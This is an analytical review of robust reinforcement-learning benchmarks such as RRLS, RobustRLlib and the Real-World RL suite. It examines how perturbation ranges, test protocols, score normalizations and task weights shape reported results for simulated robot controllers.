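The three generative methods all build on IQL, a standard offline algorithm. They beat the average of the standard algorithms by 9.8 points but beat IQL by only 2.5, so IQL must be about 7.3 points above that average without any robustness training. Picking a good standard algorithm therefore helped nearly as much as picking a typical robust one.

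The best base algorithm also depends on the task. Methods that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the walking and running tasks, while methods that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better on the online maze task and car racing.

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods which explicitly model changes in the dynamics cope best with such changes. The evidence for this is thin among online methods. The environment-centric family gains 1.1 points more than the learner-centric family when each is compared with its own base algorithms, but only 0.1 more when both are compared with the standard average, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Among offline methods, the generative family has the highest scores, but it improved on IQL by 2.5 points, while the offline version of ATLA improved on it by 3.8, even though ATLA is designed to resist false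 observations.

The online methods' gains over their base algorithms are more convincing, since both intervals lie well above zero. The intervals account for chance variation in training but not for the choice of tasks or methods. The comparison was also not quite even, because ATLA and ATLA-SA, two of the three methods in the learner-centric row, trained for about 5 million steps, while plain PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept the budgets from ATLA's original study. ATLA-SA also has a memory of up to 100 steps, which plain PPO lacks. Training PPO with the same memory for 5 million steps would show how much of the 5.5-point gain comes from training against an adversary.

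## How are perturbation ranges chosen?

The simulator doesn't determine the lower and upper limits of a perturbation range, so designers have to choose them. Designers of the main suites have tuned the limits to a trained controller, copied them from an earlier paper, set them as percentages of the normal value, or based them on a real machine. The choice affects what a score means. If a friction range comes from measurements of a warehouse floor, a controller's lowest return over that range is evidence about how it would perform in the warehouse. That return would mainly be a comparison with D4PG if the range were instead set to end where D4PG starts to fail.

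### Ranges tuned to a reference controller

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues calibrated the Real-World RL suite on the agents they tested, using trained D4PG controllers to set the difficulty levels for physical quantities. The cart-pole's pole is normally 1.0 metre long, and its length varies from 0.9 to 1.1 metres in the mildest range and from 0.3 to 3.0 metres in the widest. The quadruped's shin is normally 0.25 metres long and can be as long as 2.0 metres.

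The advantage of this method is that the test can be used to rank agents. A range is useless for ranking if every agent scores 990 or every agent scores 5. It is hard to predict from physics alone which part of a range will be useful, because a task can become harder in more than one way. For example, if we ignore the cart's motion, the lean of a uniform pole of length *L* that is starting to tip grows about 2.7-fold every √(2*L*/3*g*) seconds, where *g* is gravitational acceleration. That time is 0.26 seconds for the normal pole but only 0.14 for the shortest one, so a controller acting 100 times a second has 14 steps to react instead of 26. The longest pole tips more slowly, but if its thickness and material stay the same, it is three times as heavy and its centre is three times as far from the pivot, so swinging it upright takes nine times the energy. Both ends of the range are therefore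 hard, and a sweep with a trained controller measures how hard each one is.

The drawback is that the levels are specific to the controller used to set them. On the quadruped, the combined Medium level was nearly impossible for D4PG, but Sampled MuZero handled it comfortably a year later. The method is also somewhat circular. If designers widen a range until a controller struggles, its struggles in that range are not evidence that such failures are common in practice. The same applies to the ranges that Packer and colleagues set by hand.

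The Real-World RL suite's ranges for the humanoid's joint damping, which is a joint's resistance to movement, look wrong. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list the normal value as 0.1, but the three mildest ranges are 0.6 to 0.8, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 1.0. If the figures are right, the mildest level makes the joints resist at least six times as strongly as normal, and the next two levels come closer to normal as they widen. All three ranges are centred on 0.7, so the 0.1 may be a misprint. Anyone using these levels should first check the damping in the simulator's own model.

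### Ranges copied from earlier papers

Zouitine and colleagues took the mass and friction ranges of RRLS from the M2TD3 paper by Tanabe and colleagues and based its force ranges on the RARL paper. Copying makes results easier to compare, because a new method can face the same test as the old ones. It also passes on whatever reasons the first authors had, or didn't have. These are the ranges for the largest version of each task:

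| Task | Quantities varied | Normal values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Mass of torso, front left leg, front right leg | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.1–3.0, 0.01–3.0, 0.01–3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Floor friction, mass of torso, back thigh | 0.4, 6.36, 1.53 | 0.1–4.0, 0.1–7.0, 0.1–3.0 |
| Hopper | Floor friction, mass of torso, thigh | 1.0, 3.53, 3.93 | 0.1–3.0, 0.1–3.0, 0.1–4.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | Mass of torso, right foot, left thigh | 8.32, 1.77, 4.53 | 0.1–16.0, 0.1–5.0, 0.1–8.0 |
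| InvertedPendulum | Mass of pole, cart | 4.90, 9.42 | 1.0–31.0, 1.0–11.0 |
| Walker | Floor friction, mass of torso, thigh | 0.7, 3.53, 3.93 | 0.1–4.0, 0.1–5.0, 0.1–6.0 |

Tanabe and colleagues give two examples of why a parameter might be uncertain. Mass-produced robot arms differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, and a single arm changes slowly as it ages. Their ranges are far wider than either of these would explain. For example, Ant's front left leg can be 75 times its normal mass. They give no physical reason for the limits.

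They did check that the ranges were hard, by training plain TD3 in the nominal environment and testing it across each one. The results for four of the one-parameter versions show how uneven the ranges are:

| Task and quantity | Normal value | Range | TD3's worst-case return, as a share of its nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup, torso mass | 8.32 | 0.1–16.0 | 79% |
| Ant, torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 | 74% |
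| Hopper, floor friction | 1.0 | 0.1–3.0 | 13% |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass | 4.90 | 1.0–31.0 | 2% |

The width of a perturbation range is a poor guide to its difficulty. A controller with no robustness training keeps about three-quarters of its return when Ant's torso is nine times as heavy. Tripling the friction is a much smaller change numerically, but it falls within a range where Hopper performs very badly.

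The position of the normal value within the range also varies widely. For each of Ant's three masses, one of the ten values on the RRLS grid is below normal and nine are above, so 729 of the 1,000 test environments have a heavier torso and two heavier front legs. The two lowest values for the front left leg are 0.01, a quarter of the normal mass, and about 0.34, more than eight times the normal mass. The "average-case return" on Ant is therefore mostly an average over robots with front legs far heavier than normal. For HalfCheetah's torso, nine values are below normal and one is above.

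In RRLS, Hopper's normal torso mass of 3.53 lies outside the perturbation range of 0.1 to 3.0. This is probably not a typing error, because Tanabe and colleagues use the same numbers and mention that the two larger Hopper versions exclude the original value. Every Hopper in those versions has a torso at least 15% lighter than normal. Plain TD3, whose score is the zero point of the RRLS scale, therefore trains on the normal Hopper, which never appears in the test.

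Some of the ranges changed during or before the copying. In both papers, the humanoid's right foot can reach a mass of 8.0 in the two-parameter version but only 5.0 in the three-parameter version, so the version with more parameters is, oddly, milder in that respect. However, the maximum friction for the one-parameter HalfCheetah is 4.0 in the M2TD3 paper and 3.0 in RRLS, and this difference matters a good deal.

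The force ranges have even less justification. Pinto and colleagues treat the size of the adversary's force as a setting to tune. A stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse cases, but one that is too strong makes learning unstable and, at the extreme, can prevent the controller from ever succeeding. The right size would depend on the robot. SuReLI's code nevertheless allows −3 to 3 for each component of the force on Ant, and Zouitine and colleagues list the same limits for all six robots. If the units are newtons and kilograms, a force of 3 is about 93% of the weight of Ant's torso but under 4% of the weight of the humanoid's torso. Ant and HumanoidStandup were also absent from the original RARL experiments, so the choice of where to push them must have come from another source.

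For Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues also borrowed a range from earlier work, taking the gravity range for their Ant test from the paper that introduced OMPO. Gravity only increases in this test. Stronger gravity changes only the robot's weight, whereas a heavy load would also make it slower to speed up and stop.

### Percentages of the normal value

In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues move away from the normal value in steps. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they multiply gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at level Q1, 0.8 or 1.2 at Q2, 0.7 or 1.3 at Q3, and 0.6 or 1.4 at Q4.

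The easiest method to explain and repeat centres each range on the normal environment and treats increases and decreases alike. Setting the levels doesn't require a trained controller or a real robot. The method also avoids the lopsided ranges of Ant and the omission of Hopper's torso.

But equal percentage changes are rarely equal in practice. Gravity varies by about half a per cent over the Earth's surface, so even Q1 is far outside anything a robot would meet on Earth, while friction can easily halve when a floor gets wet. Equal percentages also aren't equally demanding for the robot. Holding a leg still at a given angle takes 40% more torque when gravity is 40% stronger, which leaves the motors with the same reserve as motors at 71% strength in normal gravity. By this rough measure, gravity at Q4 is about as demanding as weak motors at Q3.

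Percentages also have no meaning when the normal value is zero. The ordinary lunar-lander task has no wind, for example, so its wind levels have to be chosen directly as forces, from 5 or 10 newtons at Q1 to 25 or 30 at Q4.

Outside the three running robots, the steps are less regular:

| Task and quantity | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching for a point, motor strength | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
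| Open maze, motor strength | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| U-shaped maze, motor strength | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Lunar lander, gravity | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.75, 1.25 |
| Robot hand opening a door, latch friction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues order the levels by distance from the normal value. In the top row, a motor strength of 2 ranks as a larger perturbation than 0.1 because it is further from the normal strength of 1. In proportion, though, 0.1 is a tenfold change and 2 is only a twofold change. It would be surprising if the stronger motor were harder to cope with, yet Q4 contains only that motor. In the next two tasks down, Q4 includes both motors at a fifth of their normal strength and motors 20% stronger than normal.

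The rule can also put settings that are equally far from normal in different levels, as it does with gravity at 1.15 and 0.85 for the lunar lander. These irregularities weaken any conclusion drawn from scores pooled by level, such as the finding that robust methods' lead shrinks from Q1 to Q4. For the running robots, the levels do progress steadily.

A percentage range can overlap with a method's training range, even though its name doesn't show this. RobustRLlib's version of domain randomization with SAC trains those three robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. Q1 therefore tests this method at the edge of its training range, while Q2 to Q4 test it outside that range. All four levels are new to a controller trained only in the nominal environment.

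### Ranges taken from real machines

An engineer who has the robot can measure it. Some quantities need only a scale or a ruler. For others, such as friction inside a joint, the usual method is *system identification*. The engineer sends a known series of commands to the robot, records how it moves, and runs the same commands in the simulator under many candidate parameter settings θ. The mismatch for each setting is

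$$E(\theta) = \sum_t \left\lVert x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) \right\rVert^2$$

where *x* is the recorded or simulated position at each time step. The best estimate is the setting θ̂ with the smallest mismatch. A perturbation range can then contain every setting that fits almost as well:

$$\Theta = \{\theta : E(\theta) \le E(\hat{\theta}) + \delta\}$$

where δ allows for noise in the sensors.

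This set is often not a box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer can measure only a cart's acceleration. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the measurements fix the ratio of motor strength to mass, perhaps to within 5%, but can't distinguish a heavy cart with a strong motor from a light cart with a weak one. Strength and mass might each be uncertain by 30%. A box built from those two intervals contains a cart with 0.7 times the strength and 1.3 times the mass, which would accelerate at 54% of the normal rate, and the measurements rule that out. A worst-case score over the box would probably come from such a corner, and training a controller for that corner would prepare it for values the real cart can't have. RRLS uses boxes for all its mass and friction ranges.

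Chen and colleagues based their ranges on measurements from a two-armed robot that fits a battery into a computer mouse. Hardware logs showed a delay of 83 milliseconds before commands took effect and command noise of 0.020 radians, a little over one degree. They set Q2 to these values, so Q1 is milder than the real machine and Q3 and Q4 are harsher. A drop in performance at Q2 is therefore a warning about this particular robot, while a drop at Q4 helps show how much margin it has.

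Those logs also help in judging the delays in other test suites, although a different robot would have a different delay. The Easy level of the Real-World RL suite delays the walker's commands by 75 milliseconds and its observations by another 75. These delays are roughly realistic, even though they were calibrated on learning agents. The longest delay in RobustRLlib's separate latency tests on Hopper is 16 milliseconds, about a fifth of the delay in the battery robot. A Hopper controller could therefore pass all of these latency tests and still fail on hardware that slow.

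Measurements describe one machine on the day of the test, so they miss later wear and differences from other machines on the production line. Fitting a simulator to them also adjusts only the parameters the simulator has. If a cable pulls on the real arm but the simulator has no cable, the fit will compensate by changing another parameter, perhaps friction, and the resulting range will be narrow and wrong.

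### Borrowing from robots that worked

Most research groups have no robot to measure, and an alternative is to borrow ranges from engineers who trained a controller in simulation and then ran it on hardware. Chen and colleagues did this for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with training ranges from OmniH2O (2024), a system for steering a humanoid robot by copying a person's movements. They then placed most of their hardest tests just outside:

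| Quantity | Training range | Test value outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts, relative to normal | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Centre of mass, shift from normal | up to 0.1 m | 0.15 m forward |
| Noise in motor torque, share of maximum | 10% | 20% |
| Delay of commands | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

These ranges have some support because a controller trained on similar ones has worked on a real robot. But this shows only that the ranges were good enough for training. They may have been much wider than the true uncertainty, or too narrow to cover some variation that the robot never encountered. Engineers choose a training range because they think it will help the robot learn, so it isn't an estimate of the robot's actual properties in the way a measured range is.

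The borrowed numbers can also change on the way. For a test that combines several perturbations on Hopper, Chen and colleagues adapted the same humanoid's ranges, and they describe the table of settings as the reference system's own. The Hopper ranges are narrower, though, and the pattern is exact. Raising each limit in the humanoid's training range to the power 0.6 gives the corresponding limit for Hopper:

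| Quantity | Humanoid range | Same limits to the power 0.6 | Hopper range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.38 to 1.06 | 0.38 to 1.06 |
| Mass of body parts | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Motor gain or strength | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.84 to 1.14 | 0.84 to 1.14 |

The friction row also changes what the numbers mean. In the humanoid's range, 0.2 is a friction coefficient, while in Hopper's range, 0.38 multiplies the normal coefficient. Shrinking the ranges may be sensible, since a one-legged robot falls more easily than a humanoid with a well-trained balance controller. But the success of OmniH2O's original ranges on hardware is not a reason to trust the adjusted ranges for Hopper.

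The other combined test uses Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object, with ranges adapted from work on robot arms by Peng and colleagues (2018). The mass of each link of the arm varies from 0.03 to 32 times normal, motor strength from 0.18 to 5.7 times, and joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. These ranges are far wider than anyone's actual uncertainty about a robot arm. They look like ordinary ranges widened by raising their limits to the power 2.5, which would turn 0.25 and 4 into 0.03 and 32 for mass, 0.5 and 2 into 0.18 and 5.7 for motor strength, and 0.2 and 20 into 0.02 and about 1,800 for damping. If that is what happened, a fairly generous 16-fold range for link mass became a roughly thousand-fold one. The finding that changes in the dynamics did the most damage on Pusher is hard to separate from the choice of such wide ranges.

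### What an eightfold shin does to a leg

The label on a perturbation can hide how much it changes. The widest range for the quadruped in the Real-World RL suite includes a shin eight times its normal length, and the effect of that depends on what else stays the same. For a shin that is a uniform rod of mass *m* and length *L*, the torque needed at the knee to hold it level is *mgL*/2. Its moment of inertia about the knee, which measures how hard it is to start or stop swinging, is *mL*²/3. Here are three ways to make the rod eight times as long:

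| What stays fixed | Mass | Torque to hold the shin level | Moment of inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 1× | 8× | 64× |
| Thickness and density | 8× | 64× | 512× |
| Proportions and density | 512× | 4,096× | 32,768× |

MuJoCo computes a part's mass from its shape and density unless the model file specifies the mass directly. A shin made longer but not thicker therefore approximately follows the middle row. With the same knee motor, it accelerates 512 times more slowly, even ignoring gravity. An engineer building such a leg would use a bigger motor or, more likely, a hollow shin.

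Changing the leg's length also changes its natural rhythm, whatever its mass. A uniform rod hanging freely from one end takes about 0.8 seconds to swing back and forth if it is 0.25 metres long, and about 2.3 seconds if it is 2 metres long. A controller that has learned to time its steps to a short leg has to unlearn that rhythm for a longer one, which it can't do once it is frozen.

A small change in the length of a body part can cause a much larger change in its moment of inertia. The mildest range for the walker's thigh ends at 0.25 metres, 11% above normal, which raises the thigh's moment of inertia by 37% if its thickness and density stay fixed. At 0.7 metres, the top of the widest range, the increase is about 30-fold. In a mass test, making a part 11% heavier raises its inertia by only 11%. If a study reports just "an 11% change to the thigh", the change could be in either length or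 mass.

It can still be reasonable to test a robot that nobody would build. Engineers load a bridge model until it breaks to learn its limits, and it is also useful to know where a controller fails, even if no real leg would have those properties. But averaging scores over the whole range or taking the minimum score causes problems. The minimum will usually come from the least realistic body in the test, where two controllers that differ in every realistic case may both score zero.

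### Could any controller cope?

A low worst-case return may mean that the controller is poor, or that the task is impossible somewhere in the range. If a floor has no grip at all, a walker that pushes only with its feet cannot gain speed, and every controller will fail alike. It helps to know the best possible return at each point, and there is a simple limit. No controller can do better under the transition rule *P* than the best specialist for *P*, so

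$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P) \;\le\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi, P)$$

The robust objective is the highest worst-case return that a single controller can achieve across the perturbation range. It cannot exceed the return of the best specialist in the environment where specialists do worst. If specialists reach only 400 on the slickest floor, no robust method will have a worst-case return above 400, and a worst-case return of 380 is excellent.

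Tanabe and colleagues note that when a range includes the normal value, the best return in the nominal environment is an upper bound on the worst-case return. They call this bound trivial, and it is often too loose to be useful. It also fails for the two larger versions of Hopper, because their range excludes the normal torso and a lighter Hopper might be easier to control than the original.

To estimate the tighter ceiling, a researcher can train an ordinary controller separately at each point. A full RRLS grid of 1,000 points, with 5 million training steps for each, would take 5 billion steps per random seed. Training only at the eight corners of the box and at its centre would take 45 million, but the corners may miss the worst point. When Tanabe and colleagues trained M2TD3 on HalfCheetah with friction between 0.1 and 4.0, the worst friction kept moving between the two ends of the range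 and 0.5, which is near the normal value of 0.4. It would be better to also train at the points where existing controllers score lowest.

A specialist's failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible, because training can fail on a task that is possible. On Ant with all three masses varying, Tanabe and colleagues reported a worst-case return of about 100 for M2TD3. Zouitine and colleagues then ran the official M2TD3 code on the same ranges, for the same number of training steps, and got about 2,320. A change in the simulated task between the two studies may explain the gap. Either way, the first figure alone might have suggested that an Ant with heavy legs can't walk, and as a ceiling it would have been too low by a factor of more than 20.

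Hopper also shows that one method's low worst-case returns don't prove a range is impossible. M2TD3's worst-case returns on Hopper were low in both studies, at a little under 300 with three varying parameters, but IWOCS did several times better.

The ceiling from specialists can also be too high. Each specialist is trained on one body, whereas a robust controller has to act before it knows which body it has. Specialists may easily handle every point in a range that no single controller can handle, if the points call for opposite actions and the robot falls before the controller can tell them apart. To test for this, a researcher could train another controller across the whole range and let it observe the masses and friction directly. If it matches the specialists and an ordinary robust controller doesn't, the ordinary controller probably does worse because it doesn't know the body. If it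 does much worse than the specialists, a single network may be unable to learn so many gaits with the training it had, and more training or a larger network could help.

None of the four main suites provides this kind of ceiling for its ranges. Adding one would be useful, and it would take fairly little work for the one-parameter tasks, where ten specialists would cover the whole grid.

### When a different range gives a different answer

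The best direct evidence for Gu and colleagues' warning about disturbance settings comes from Tanabe and colleagues, who ran two of their friction tasks again with the upper limit reduced. These are the worst-case returns, with standard errors over ten training runs:

| Task | Friction range | Plain TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.1–3.0 | 400 ± 20 | 528 ± 255 | 621 ± 45 |
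| Hopper | 0.1–2.0 | 2,840 ± 220 | 3,420 ± 110 | 2,880 ± 320 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–4.0 | −340 ± 40 | 3,190 ± 80 | 3,140 ± 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–3.0 | 30 ± 110 | 6,760 ± 180 | 5,270 ± 120 |

Plain TD3 trained only at the normal friction, so its two Hopper rows differ only in the test range. With friction up to 3.0, the controller looks very fragile. With friction up to 2.0, double the normal value, its worst result is only about 6% below its nominal return of 3,010, and M2TD3 has almost no advantage over it. Whether Hopper needs robust training therefore depends on whether anyone expects a floor with a friction coefficient between 2 and 3. For comparison, the coefficient for rubber on dry concrete is usually around 1.

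On HalfCheetah, domain randomization and M2TD3 score about the same when friction goes up to 4.0, but domain randomization scores about 1,500 higher when the maximum is 3.0, a gap far too large for chance. Both methods were trained on the same range they were tested on, so their new scores reflect changes in both training and testing. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little across a small range, maximizing the average also raises the minimum, and M2TD3's more difficult search for the worst case then does more harm than good. Domain randomization also moves ahead on Hopper, but the errors are too large to be sure.

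This is why the copying error in RRLS matters. Zouitine and colleagues list the friction range for the one-parameter HalfCheetah task as 0.1 to 3.0, which gives the reduced range under the full range's name. Their published comparison is unaffected because it used the three-parameter version, where friction still goes up to 4.0. But two groups could report worst-case returns on "HalfCheetah 1" using different ranges, one from the M2TD3 paper and the other from RRLS. One group would find the two methods level, and the other would find domain randomization well ahead.

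## How do the test protocol and the score affect the result?

Two research groups can test the same algorithms on the same task and perturbation range and still rank them differently. They may introduce the perturbation at different times, let different algorithms train on the test range, or summarize the returns in different ways.

### Learning in a disturbed world or coping with a change

Training and testing can each take place with or without the perturbation, so there are four possible experiments:

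| | Tested without the perturbation | Tested with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without it** | Nominal score | Ability to withstand an unseen change |
| **Trained with it** | Ability to learn from disturbed experience | Ability to learn the disturbed task |

Most experiments with the Real-World RL suite belong in the bottom right cell. RRLS and RobustRLlib normally freeze the policy before testing it. Robust-Gymnasium offers both protocols, which it calls "in-training" and "post-training".

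Results can change completely depending on whether the physics varies during training or only afterwards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that many trained D4PG controllers failed when the physics changed, but when it varied throughout training, wider ranges mainly slowed learning. An agent trained with many thigh lengths can try to learn a gait that suits them all, while a frozen policy can't learn a new one.

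Some perturbations make sense in only one of the protocols. Late or noisy rewards can't affect a frozen policy, so Chen and colleagues make an exception and apply these perturbations during training. They add noise to the rewards or deliver them in batches every 4 to 64 steps, then test the finished policy on the undisturbed task.

A frozen-policy test suits an engineer who trains a controller in simulation and then installs it in a machine, while training under perturbation suits one whose machine has to learn while it operates. In the second case, the performance lost during learning also matters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure this as *regret*, the return the agent loses, compared with the best final policy, before its performance stabilizes. DMPO's regret was almost ten times D4PG's.

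The paper also measures how stable each agent is afterwards, but its account is inconsistent. The text defines instability as the percentage of later episodes that fall below a threshold, but the printed formula counts the episodes at or above it. The results section describes DMPO as less stable than D4PG on every task except the cart-pole, while the conclusion calls DMPO significantly more stable. The two sections may have interpreted the same bars in opposite ways.

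*Robust Gymnasium* compares the two protocols only for standard algorithms. Its main experiments with robust methods all use in-training evaluation, so they can't show how those methods would perform under a change that was absent from training.

### Who has practised on the test range?

A policy frozen before testing may still have trained on environments like those in the test. In RRLS, domain randomization draws its training environments from the same parameter ranges as the test grid, and M2TD3 searches those ranges for cases where the policy performs badly, whereas plain TD3 trains on a single set of parameter values. With 5 million training steps and at most 1,000 steps per episode, domain randomization gets at least 5,000 training episodes, or about five for every environment on the three-parameter grid.

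Training on the test range is defensible because robust optimization takes the range as given. An engineer who knows that a robot will carry between 0 and 5 kilograms should train on those loads, and the useful comparison is then between methods that are all given the range. RRLS makes that comparison for M2TD3 and domain randomization. TD3's score is a baseline for measuring the combined benefit of knowing the range and having a method that uses it.

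One objection to testing a controller only within its training range is that it never faces unfamiliar conditions. If it was trained and tested on loads of 0 to 5 kilograms, a high score is only indirect evidence that it can handle 7. In 2018, Packer and colleagues reported separate scores for conditions inside the training range (interpolation) and outside it (extrapolation).

RobustRLlib tends to test controllers beyond the conditions they trained on. In its U-shaped maze, the SAC version of domain randomization trains with friction forces of up to 7.5 newtons, and the tests use 10 to 40. The humanoid experiment tests both inside and outside the range of varied physics used to train three of its five methods. Of the 31 test conditions, two are nominal, six lie inside that range, 18 on its boundary and five beyond it. Chen and colleagues compute the humanoid's performance score from the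 five conditions beyond the range, but its survival score from command delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, of which the training range covers 20 to 60. For these three methods, the performance score therefore measures only extrapolation, while the survival score also reflects delays covered in training.

### What is a score of 1.0 worth?

To put its tasks on one scale, RRLS converts a return *v* to

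$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert}$$

On Hopper, the worst-case returns are 69.3 for TD3, 245.0 for domain randomization and 273.6 for M2TD3. Domain randomization's score is therefore (245.0 − 69.3) / (273.6 − 69.3) = 0.86. These are the raw worst-case returns that Zouitine and colleagues give in an appendix, with the size of one unit of score on each task:

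| Task | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | One unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | 2,446 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 2,578 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 204 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 7,324 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 2,100 |

M2TD3 scores exactly 1.0 in every row. On Ant, that score represents a rise from a slightly negative return under TD3 to 2,323. On HumanoidStandup, it represents an 11% rise over TD3, and M2TD3's standard deviation across seeds is 24,317, more than three times the rise. The difference between the two means has a standard error of about 9,300, so the true difference could easily be zero. If M2TD3 had come out slightly below TD3, its score would have been −1.0. All the HumanoidStandup scores are measured in units of this difference, which may be mostly noise.

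The results look different on a fixed scale where a random policy's return is 0 and an "optimal" policy's is 100. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both returns for four of these robots. On this scale, M2TD3's worst case scores about 60 on Ant, 56 on Walker, 21 on HalfCheetah and only 8 on Hopper. The RRLS score does not show that every method performed very poorly somewhere in Hopper's range.

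Fixed scales also have problems, because the score depends on the reference returns chosen. The "optimal" return for Ant is 3,942, but domain randomization averaged 7,501 across the whole RRLS grid, so either the tasks differ or 3,942 is not optimal. For Walker2d, RobustRLlib's top reference return is 4,592 instead of 3,946, which would lower M2TD3's score from 56 to 48.

A score of 100 also means different things within RobustRLlib. On Hopper it is an expert's return, but on the open maze and the lunar lander it is the nominal return of IQL, one of the algorithms in the comparison. The return chosen as 100 affects how much a task counts in the average, because doubling the distance between the two reference returns halves every gap between the algorithms' scores on that task.

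Rescaling a score cannot recover information that the score leaves out. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot arm opens a drawer under altered friction, masses and delays. Two methods, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, both opened it in 99.6% of episodes, so a score that counted only success would rate them equally. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint strain limit in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

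### The lowest of a thousand readings

Noise tends to make the lowest reading on a grid too low. To see by how much, suppose a controller has the same true return in all *K* environments. The measured mean in each environment has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of single-episode returns and *n* is the number of episodes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that every measured mean stays above a line *z* standard errors below the truth is

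$$\left(1 - \Phi(-z)\right)^K$$

where Φ(−*z*) is the probability that a single mean falls below the line. For *z* = 3.2, this is about 0.00069, and 0.99931 to the power 1,000 is about 0.50. Half the time, then, the lowest of 1,000 means is more than 3.2 standard errors too low. The average error is also about 3.2 standard errors. It is about 2.5 with 100 environments and 1.5 with 10, so a three-parameter task can look harder than a one-parameter task even if it isn't.

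If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 500, five episodes per environment give a standard error of 224 and a worst-case return that is about 720 too low. With 30 episodes, as in the experiments of Tanabe and colleagues, the worst-case return is about 300 too low. Using more seeds doesn't help if the minimum is taken separately for each seed, because all of those minimums are too low.

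The downward bias in the measured worst case is smaller when one environment is far worse than the rest, since that environment will have the lowest reading anyway. The score therefore most underrates controllers that perform evenly across environments, which are the ones it is supposed to reward. Suppose controller A earns 1,000 in every environment, while B earns 700 in one and 1,000 in the others. With a standard error of 100, their measured worst cases will average about 675 and 645, so a true gap of 300 shrinks to about 30.

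*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the highest evaluation return from each training run, which will usually overstate the performance of an agent whose results fluctuate. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) explains that when several bidders independently estimate the value of the same object, the winning bid tends to be too high.

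Running more episodes in every environment would reduce the bias, but halving it takes four times as many. A remedy that needs fewer episodes is to find the worst environment and then test the controller there again on fresh episodes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a policy looks too good on the data that helped to select it, and evaluates policies on held-out data to avoid this.

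The second test gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen environment. But that environment may not be the true worst one, so the new figure tends to overestimate the true minimum on the grid. The original figure tends to underestimate it, so I would report both. Retesting the 20 lowest environments with 100 episodes each takes 2,000 episodes, compared with 5,000 for the original grid.

Another option is to use a less extreme score than the worst case. The 5% quantile is the return that the controller exceeds in 95% of environments. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5% is the mean return over the worst 5% of environments, which is 50 on a grid of 1,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends reporting tail measures like these along with the worst case for safety-critical tasks, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also suggest CVaR. For the controller with equal returns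 everywhere, noise lowers the quantile by about 1.6 standard errors and CVaR by about 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the worst case.

These scores also change what the test measures, because a severe failure in a single environment barely moves the quantile and has only a one-fiftieth weight in the CVaR. That may be right if the environment is an implausible combination of extreme parameter values, but it would be wrong for an ordinary condition such as a wet floor.

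The worst-case score also depends on whether we take the minimum before or after averaging across training runs. For example, one run might produce a walker that scores 200 on slippery floors and 900 on sticky ones, while another produces the reverse. If we take each run's minimum and then average, the score is 200. If we average the runs first, each floor scores 550, so the minimum is 550. The 200 is more relevant because an engineer installs only one controller. Zouitine and colleagues publish a spread across seeds for their worst-case scores, which suggests that they took the minimum first.

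### How much should each task count?

Raw returns from different tasks can't be averaged directly, because tasks with larger returns would dominate the score. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* gives the example of two humanoid tasks whose success thresholds are 12,000 and 700. Even if returns are put on a common scale, someone still has to choose how much weight each task gets in the average.

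Chen and colleagues average the configurations within each factor (such as gravity), then the factors within each task, and then the tasks. This gives the three running robots 50% of the weight. They would have 65% if every configuration counted equally, because they supply 72 of the 110 online configurations. One configuration of the robot arm that reaches for a point counts three times as much as one of Hopper, because the arm has 8 configurations and Hopper has 24.

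Such a shift can reverse a ranking. As an invented example, suppose that algorithm A leads by 20 points on the running robots and trails by 25 on the other three tasks. It loses by 2.5 points on average if tasks are weighted equally, but wins by 4.5 if configurations are. RobustRLlib's results show a similar split between methods like SAC and methods like PPO. Equal task weights seem more sensible to me, since the number of gravity settings in a test has nothing to do with how much running matters. The average still depends on which tasks the designers included.

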